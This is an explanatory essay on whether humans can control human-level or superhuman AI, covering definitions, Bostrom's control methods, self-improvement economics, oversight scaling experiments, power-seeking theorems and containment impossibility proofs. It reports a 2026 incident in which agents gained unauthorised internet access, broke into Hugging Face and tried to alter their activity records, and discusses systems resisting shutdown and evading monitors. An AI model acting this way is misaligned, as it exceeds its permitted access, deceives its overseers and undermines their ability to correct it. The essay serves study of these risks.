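# Controlling human-level machine intelligence after it arrives: can its influence be limited?

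## What "human-level", "control" and "influence" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of the intellectual work that only people used to do, and several companies want to build systems that could do nearly all of it. The control problem is whether people could still direct, correct or stop such a system, and so limit its effects on the world. Mathematicians raised the problem in the 1950s, philosophers wrote about it at length in the 2010s, and engineers have since begun to test possible solutions on working systems. Some of the disagreement about it arises because writers use the same words, especially "human-level", to mean different things.

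Human-level machine intelligence is an AI system that does nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds all people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither definition specifies how many tasks count as "nearly all", and the first doesn't specify how skilled the person must be. Researchers who need a definition that settles whether a system qualifies, usually so they can ask forecasters when one will exist, have filled those gaps in quite different ways.

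### Three definitions and one uneven system

The most demanding of the well-known definitions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task, including physical work such as plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) leaves out manual work but requires the system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses several thresholds instead of one. It grades a general system by the share of skilled adults it matches across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The system is "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert"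 at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. Narrow skills are graded separately.

Suppose a system beats 99% of mathematicians and programmers, handles legal drafting, bookkeeping and other desk work about as well as a 60th-percentile professional, and cannot repair a boiler. It is a competent general intelligence under the levels scheme, with virtuoso skill in two narrow fields. It does not meet the Institute's definition, which requires the 90th percentile. If all its desk work rose to the 95th percentile, it would meet the Institute's definition, but it would not meet the AI Impacts definition until it could also repair the boiler for less than a plumber charges.

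The wording affects forecasts as well as verdicts. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks, but only by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the phrasing probably accounts for most of the gap.

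How hard a system is to control depends a great deal on what it can do in planning, persuasion, software and research, and hardly at all on boilers or labour costs. A system could be hard to stop without meeting any of the three definitions.

### Where systems stood in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later found an error that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth. By May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) notes that measurements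 above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the figure reflects the test's upper limit as much as the model's ability. The measure also requires success only half the time, which employers would not accept from a worker for long.

Mathematics shows the same thing happening to a benchmark. When Epoch AI, a research institute, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

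Open-ended work has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases with a model that Anthropic has since replaced prove little about the newest systems, but they fit the uneven profile of the imaginary system above better than the mathematics scores do.

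Forecasts of when such systems will arrive vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 2050 as the median year if they do. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 2047. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Some of the spread comes from the differing definitions described above, and some from real disagreement about the pace of progress. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

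### Control as setting and getting goals

Writers on "loss of control" to AI seldom say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint and defines being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anybody does. Someone who wins a fair lottery gets what they wanted but is not in control, because they could not do it reliably. The goal may be vague, such as staying solvent, and it may belong to a person, a firm or a whole research community.

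Chin and colleagues hold that control has four requirements, and one of their own examples, a parcel company, can illustrate them all.

- **Setting goals, and changing them.** When snow closes a road, getting a particular truckload through on time stops being attainable. The company must be able to pick another goal, such as sending the load by other transport or cancelling it.
- **A working control loop.** The company has to sense where its parcels are, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense again to find out what the intervention changed.
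- **Enough variety of response.** The range of things the company can do must match the range of things that can go wrong. If all it can do about a closed road is wait, it does not have enough.
- **Sufficient goal alignment.** The drivers' goals must fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver who wants to learn the guitar in the evenings is no problem, but one who wants to get home early and abandons the last ten parcels is.

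The third requirement comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It depends partly on how often the controller checks and responds, which matters for AI. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and only the second counts here, because unused capacity does not counter a disturbance. The third and fourth requirements conflict with each other. Drivers with more discretion can cope with more surprises, but they also have more ways to go against the company's wishes. Anyone who delegates work to a capable AI system faces the same trade-off.

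Control in this sense is always someone's control over a particular goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s), which gives "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system good enough to attain it reliably. One is in control of a goal g if f(g, s) is "yes" for some available s. A person or a government can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. For example, a delivery company can control whether parcels arrive without controlling how its drivers take corners. So "will humanity lose control?" has no single answer until someone specifies who counts as humanity and which goals are at stake.

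Chin and colleagues observe that most of the literature is about control of the AI itself, meaning whether people can constrain what it does. People ultimately want control of other things, like the supply of food, and they can have one kind of control without the other. A company can get its parcels delivered without driving the van. People can also lose control of an outcome without any AI system gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence, or journals overwhelmed by fake submissions, have lost some control over whether they fulfil their purposes. On this account, loss of control doesn't require anything close to superintelligence, and some of it has already happened.

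This correction is useful but has a limit. The company can leave the steering to the driver because it sets the routes and bonuses and can dismiss him, and he cannot prevent that. If an AI system could stop people from changing its goals or their own, the first of the four requirements would fail, and losing control of the machine would also mean losing control of the outcomes. Chin and colleagues are right that authors often assume the first loss leads to the second without showing how. It clearly need not for weak systems, but the assumption is much more reasonable for a system stronger than its overseers. Whether it holds then depends on whether people could still correct the system.

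Influence is broader than either. It is the difference a system makes to the world, by its own actions or through people who act on its output. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave customers discounts against company policy, which is direct influence. They also mention governments that rely on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force. In such a case, a system that only advises could still have enormous influence.

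### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that machines will take control is much older than the definition of human-level machine intelligence. In a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) said that we should at some stage have to expect machines to take control, as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. It is unclear how literally to take this. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of Turing's remarks, places the passage in a discussion of whether building such machines would be sensible at all, in which Turing had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs. In another remark from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing said that even if we could keep machines subservient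 by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled. He left open whether turning off the power would work.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, attacked the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they made. Learning programs for checkers could already beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. More importantly, machines were so fast that people might understand what one was doing only after it had finished, when criticising it would have no effect.

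Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In the same way, people may have a working off switch and not know when to use it until too late. This can happen even if the machine isn't clever. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of sensing rather than intervention.

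Wiener therefore concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both, and Wiener held that the two do not go together. The first argument is stronger because it needs only a difference in speed, which can be measured. The second rests on an analogy with people, who have purposes of their own, and much of the later dispute is about whether a built system must have them too.

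The statistician I. J. Good (1966) wrote about machines beyond human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, a process now called recursive self-improvement. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition leaves the control problem for the machine to solve, but the machine would do so honestly only if people had already got its aims right.

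### Bostrom's two kinds of method

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these scattered remarks into a classification in *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a post by the philosopher John Danaher, describes the control problem as the one engineers face when they create a superintelligence or, more precisely, the system that comes just before it. It resembles a house buyer's problem with an agent who knows more than the buyer and wants something different. Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains Bostrom's two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what a system can do, whatever its aims. Motivation selection shapes those aims so that the system does not use its abilities harmfully.

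Bostrom lists four types of capability control. Boxing limits the channels through which a system can act or exchange information. Stunting gives the system slow hardware, little memory or limited data, but too much stunting makes it useless and too little leaves it able to work around the limits. Tripwires shut the project down when tests detect an escape attempt, an unexpected ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing. Incentive methods set up the system's environment so that cooperating is in its interest.

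One incentive scheme shows how these proposals are meant to work. The designers give the system a final goal of collecting secret number sequences, or tokens, which its overseers hand out one at a time and can destroy. The first token is worth 99% of all the utility the system could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on, so the next token is always worth 99 times as much as all later ones together. Suppose the system believes that disobeying carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and obeying less than 1%. Disobeying would then lower its chance of getting that token by more than a percentage point, and could only improve its odds of getting the later tokens, which are worth far less and which it would probably get by obeying anyway. So it obeys. Bostrom himself doubted that this would be enough. The system might distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that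 they will be replaced, and take precautions of its own, and the people might be unable to tell whether its work was good for them. Danaher adds that the scheme looks a lot like motivation selection, and he has a point, since it works only if the system really does want the tokens.

There are also four motivation methods. Engineers can specify the system's rules or goals directly. They can limit its goals so that it has no motive to act on a large scale. They can give it a procedure for working out what it should value, instead of a finished list of values. Or they can start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and enhance its abilities.

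According to IEET, Bostrom claimed that whichever family is used must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, though readers sometimes take him to require both at once. Afterwards the system might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could constrain it. There is still a good reason to want both. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence, and that a project which holds its system back may be overtaken by someone less careful. The guide acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, because a constrained system could still be useful enough to help people reach a safer position.

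Some writers doubted that the deadline was real. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, at the power station if need be. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem: if people dislike what an AI system decides, they will change its algorithms. Developers do treat their products this way now. But both replies assume that people will notice the trouble in time and that the system cannot stop them from shutting it down or changing it. Wiener had already questioned the first assumption, and Bostrom set his deadline because he doubted the second.

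A political scientist in the same reading group made a different objection, which seems to me the more serious gap in the scheme.

He complained that people in the discussion kept saying "we", whereas politics always includes a "them", meaning rival states and agencies, some much less careful than others. Both of Bostrom's families of control methods act on the machine, and neither covers who gets to run it or how much people let it decide. The economist Robin Hanson approached this omission differently, arguing that shared institutions do more than shared values to keep neighbours peaceful, and that the same might hold for AI systems.

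Once those human choices are included, there are five kinds of limit. Limits on system access restrict the data, tools, networks and permissions a system can use. Motivation selection builds limits into the system's aims, for example by training it to accept correction. Limits on user access restrict who may use or copy the system. Developers largely give these up when they release an open-weight model, because they publish its trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can then run and alter it. Limits on authority settle which decisions people hand over to a system, however able it is. The fifth kind limits how far and how fast capability may rise, and it applies before the other four because it determines how capable a system they will have to restrain.

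## Why control might get harder past human level

People already limit what AI systems do, and for the most part the limits hold. The worry is that they will hold less well against a system that has overtaken the people who set them. The argument for this has four premises, which writers often run together:

1. Nothing holds capability at the human level, so a system that reaches it will probably go past it.
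2. Overseers judge a system's work less well as its lead over them grows.
3. Most aims are easier to reach for a system that keeps its options open, and correction or shutdown closes options.
4. A lead in ability can become power faster than people respond.

The argument depends heavily on the first premise, because if capability stopped at the level of a good professional, people could always assign overseers as capable as the machine. Poor judgement and slow responses would weaken the sensing and intervention steps of Chin and colleagues' control loop. The premise about options gives the machine a motive to resist control. Someone who rejects that premise can still expect trouble, since Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong without having any motives.

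### Whether capability stops at the human level

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees no reason why AI progress should stop at human level. Artificial systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in mind at once, and work in larger and more effective groups than any human organisation. None of these advantages requires a single system to think better than a clever person. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such groups could be. Once AI systems can do expert-level AI research for about what today's systems cost to run, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

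The premise is hard to deny in this modest form. The stronger form is that systems will pass the human level quickly, through recursive self-improvement. The 22 people who signed the Chan paper include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved model back to work almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years.

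Most of the evidence that this loop has started comes from the companies. Anthropic uses its own models to rate its research work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works fully autonomously. At level 3, Claude does large pieces of a job under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", with only high-level supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues start the same rise from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3. Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

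A company could let AI write all of its code and still progress no faster, if writing code was never what limited its progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a rising share of AI work doesn't establish recursive self-improvement, which requires the gains from one round to add to the capacity for the next. A laboratory of people, AI agents and automated tests could also improve recursively as a whole, without any one program rewriting itself.

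Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the question into a condition that data could meet or fail. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Let Ȧ be the rate at which they improve it, and C the capability of the AI systems. Past discoveries affect Ȧ directly, by making new ones easier or harder to find. They also affect it indirectly, because better algorithms give more capable systems, which help find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, ε, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

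ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

If the value is below 1, growth slows as the easy discoveries run out, and it continues only if somebody keeps adding researchers or computers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below 1. In this model, an ultraintelligent machine would bring an intelligence explosion only if the indirect loop made up the difference, whereas Good wrote that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring one.

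To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point on the index is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. For the product to exceed 1, the second factor, the extra research that each point makes possible, must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

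The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped engineers up. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

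On this calculation, the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is small. The 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. If the whole fourfold improvement had come from the last eight points, each point would have brought a 19% gain. The return to research is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Using 1.9 in Cunningham and colleagues' condition lowers the threshold from 15% to about 8%, just under the estimated gain of 9%. Because the figures come from different data, this does not establish that an explosion has begun, but it does show that one reasonable change of assumption is enough to reverse the answer.

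If returns stayed in the range that Ho and Whitfill found, and AI did all the research, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Five weeks would then bring what now takes a year. This assumes that nothing else gets in the way, and several things might:

- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If the tests must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.
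- A large training run can take three months or more, however quickly somebody designs it.
- AI may speed up only part of the work. Where two processes both use computing power, making one of them free saves only that process's share of the cost, and progress then stalls until something improves the other.

Cunningham and colleagues consider this last pattern very likely and expect it to cause spurts of growth. They also think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in tasks that can be tested quickly and reliably, such as software and mathematics. Much of the economy would be unaffected for a while, but control could still get harder, because software and research skills are among the abilities that make a system hard to restrain.

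In a newer measurement, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company's internal AI systems were probably helping it to improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. This suggests faster progress, but doesn't settle whether that progress is self-sustaining, since the leading companies have been adding staff and chips over the same years and a doubling could happen without a self-sustaining loop. The modest version of the premise doesn't depend on the answer, but the answer would affect how long people have between a system that matches them and one that far exceeds them.

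### Whether overseers can judge a system that outthinks them

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap widens. They set language models against each other in games with two roles. A Guard, usually the weaker model, tries to catch or stop a Houdini, which tries to get past it. From the win rates they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for guarding and one for evading. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

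1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give an even chance. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. Skill followed that pattern in a simple counting game in which players race to say "21". Results from the four oversight games were more varied.

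| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as general ability rises | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for harmful behaviour hidden in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
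| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Monitors improve, escapers stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The percentages already include some help for the overseer. A Guard can check a system only slightly stronger than itself, which, once trusted, checks the next, and so on up to a much stronger system. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. Small steps help when the game favours Guards, but a single step tends to be best when it favours Houdinis.

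These numbers look alarming, but they are poor forecasts. A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no oversight. The other figures are projections from lines fitted to the results, and the games themselves were less one-sided. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only slightly more than half the time. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. The researchers also had to instruct the models to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may go about it differently. The results do support the weaker claims that oversight generally gets less reliable as the gap grows and that the size of the drop depends on the task.

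Small failure rates matter when oversight is repeated. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round of oversight fails independently with probability p, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below one half after seven rounds at a 10% failure rate, and after 69 rounds at 1%. The assumptions of independence and permanence are true of some failures and clearly false of others.

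Many people doubt that control would get harder past human level, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute, and a client who isn't an engineer can see that a bridge stands up under load. Overseers can also get help from AI. In a debate, each of two strong systems has a reason to expose the other's mistakes to a weaker judge. The debate game offers some support for this, since better judges did better and better debaters gained no advantage. Outside the games, the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies judged for themselves that the agents' results fell short.

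But those researchers had already worked on the same questions themselves, which overseers of a more advanced system could not do. Much of what an overseer needs to know also has no decisive test like those for the Sudoku and the bridge. An overseer can run a large program to confirm that it does its job, but to confirm that it contains nothing harmful, they must rule out everything else it might do. AI checkers help only as far as people can trust them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge, and Chan and colleagues regard reliable AI oversight as an unsolved problem.

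The amount of work to review is a separate difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's reports that its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that staff read about 50 of them, which is 0.0001% of the activity or less. Fifty well-chosen records could be enough, but then the monitors' judgement in choosing them matters more than the judgement of the people who read them. Human approval also doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people picked, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

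### Whether most aims favour keeping options open

A system that has been switched off can't achieve anything further, so almost any aim seems to give a system some reason to stay on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gave this old argument a mathematical form. The paper uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less. A state has more power, in the paper's sense, if an optimal agent starting there could do better on average across many different ways of assigning rewards.

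A small example shows how the result works. A robot can either switch off or enter a room from which it can reach any of three other final states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to the four end states, being off gets the highest reward in a quarter of them, and switching off is optimal only in those cases. In the other three quarters, the optimal robot stays on. With 99 alternatives to being off, it would stay on in 99 out of 100 assignments.

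Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of all the options that follow another. Then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make the choice with more options optimal. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one outcome and surviving leads to many, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions. This tendency is not sinister in itself, since the same reasoning explains why a charged battery is useful for most errands.

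The theorem counts reward functions but doesn't predict which ones developers will choose. Developers don't choose at random, and they can reward a system for shutting down when asked. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, in a world small enough to write down. A trained model is not an optimal policy, and what it now aims at may differ from the reward that shaped it in training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) removed the need for optimality. It requires only that changing some parameter could redirect the system towards any of the outcomes. This extends the result to many more kinds of decision-maker, but it still counts the possible settings and doesn't predict which one training will find.

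*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out conditions for an AI system to rationally attempt a takeover. The system must choose a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and it must see at least some realistic chance of success. Because of the second condition, a system could cooperate while it is weak and stop when it is strong, even if its aims stay the same, so good behaviour in today's systems may be misleading. Any limit that lowers the chance of success also weakens the motive to try.

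There is some evidence that systems pursuing narrow aims acquire access they don't strictly need. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were instructed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. They instead coordinated, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group, and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. This fits the argument, since access was useful for the task, but it is equally consistent with agents that had no ambitions beyond the test.

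A defensible version of the premise is therefore that a system capable of long plans will often find that more access and more time would help, unless training specifically counteracts this tendency. This is a weaker claim than that AI systems will seek power. The theorem does not establish whether training can reliably counteract the tendency, which is an engineering question.

### Whether a lead becomes power faster than people respond

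In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says that people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, keep its behaviour within bounds, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that nobody could control a superintelligence in this way, because people would be working against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and that a race to build such systems would therefore defeat its own purpose. Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes his central claim that AI will "less and less bestow power", as tools do, and "more and more absorb power".

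Control might get harder partly because a system could work much faster than the people overseeing it. At 200 times human speed, it would do 1,600 hours of work in an eight-hour shift, which is most of a person's working year. A committee that met once a month would meet too rarely to control it, even if the system weren't trying to outwit anybody.

A system could also gain power because people give it up. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person. If nothing else changed, removing the waits would make the sessions five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that, in general, the more of a process AI speeds up, the more each remaining human step holds it back, and a company that keeps those steps may lose to one that doesn't. Power can move this way without anyone being defeated, so Aguirre's word "absorb" fits better than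 "seize".

Even a clever plan would still have to wait for factories to be built, goods to be shipped and permits to be issued, though. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments and supply chains take time. These delays don't always favour the defender. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at machine speed. But a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject every dose of vaccine.

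Other critics accept that AI systems may become powerful but dispute what would follow. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power, and treats whether people would lose theirs as a separate question. The answer depends on who "people" are, because a dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to examine what relations usually develop between powerful agents with conflicting goals. It concludes that even a misaligned system would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, and much more likely to cooperate with them or avoid them.

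These examples are limited because they involve agents who are each powerful enough to do serious damage in a fight, and it is disputed whether people would remain that powerful. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers less reassuring comparisons. Humans dominate stronger animals because they plan and coordinate better, and the animals' wishes have hardly counted. The British colonisation of Australia is an example involving two groups of humans. The colonists were no more intelligent than the people they dispossessed, so the case shows what an advantage in technology and organisation can do. It also took generations, so it is poor evidence for a sudden loss of control.

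This is the least certain of the four premises, and it depends most on the state of the world when such a system arrives. A system that can spend money, run software and hire people online can turn its abilities into power much more easily than one that needs a person to approve every proposal.

### Whether control is provably impossible

If these four premises only make control harder, people should be able to do something about it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that total containment is impossible in principle, because it would require a computation that no computer can perform.

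Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no single method answers this correctly in every case. Suppose one did, and call it H. Somebody could then write a program that takes any program's text, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, this new program would stop exactly when H predicted that it wouldn't. H would therefore be wrong about at least one program, so no method can always be right.

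Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would have to solve this same problem.

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and answers correctly whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I, and ask whether T would ever stop.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, does something harmful. While T runs it has no connection to the outside world, so it can do no harm itself.
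4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Give the new program to Harm. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that it never does.

This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could simulate any program, take input as complex as the state of the world, and do at least one harmful thing.

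The proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that no single procedure can give the right answer about every possible program, but people can still know that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints the date and stops is plainly harmless. The result also has little to do with intelligence. By Rice's theorem, a related result that Alfonseca and colleagues also use, no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, and this limit applies equally to accounting software.

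People can also do without a perfect detector. A checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell", and its owners could refuse to run anything not rated safe. This is consistent with the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude it by defining containment as a strategy that stops a system when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Without the second condition, containment is trivial, because one can run nothing. The main drawback of a cautious checker is that it rejects some useful programs.

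Isolating a system also doesn't require deciding whether it is harmful. The proof assumes this in its third step, where T is safe to run because it has no connection to the world. A completely isolated system is useless, and it gains some influence as soon as people act on its answers. But people can set its channels and permissions to control how much influence it has without first deciding whether it is dangerous.

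Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that people should run only programs they can verify. They reply that verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a superintelligence would need powerful sensors and a general programming language to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people will want from such a system, and it doesn't follow from computability theory. A powerful system could also write restricted programs, such as a train scheduler, which people could verify without verifying the system itself.

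One of the paper's own examples has since shown that people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify them all. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state candidates had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof. But undecidability does mean that no single method will keep working as the machines grow, and a superintelligence would be enormously larger.

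Alfonseca and colleagues say that, in the best case, people would have to accept an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero. People already accept some risk from other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard under which a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage must stay below one in 10,000 a year. But the comparison understates the risk from AI, because an AI system, unlike a reactor, could look for weaknesses in its safety case. If it did, a low average error rate could be nearly worthless.

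The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his advice from 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement "regardless of circumstances". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he gathers impossibility results from several fields and adds a paradox of his own to show that perfect obedience is incoherent. If a perfectly obedient machine is ordered to disobey, obeying the order counts as disobeying, and disobeying it counts as obeying. This paradox proves very little, because people control dogs, ships and civil services without getting obedience to every possible order. Control in Chin and colleagues' sense also concerns only plausible goals, and nobody has a goal that the order "disobey" expresses.

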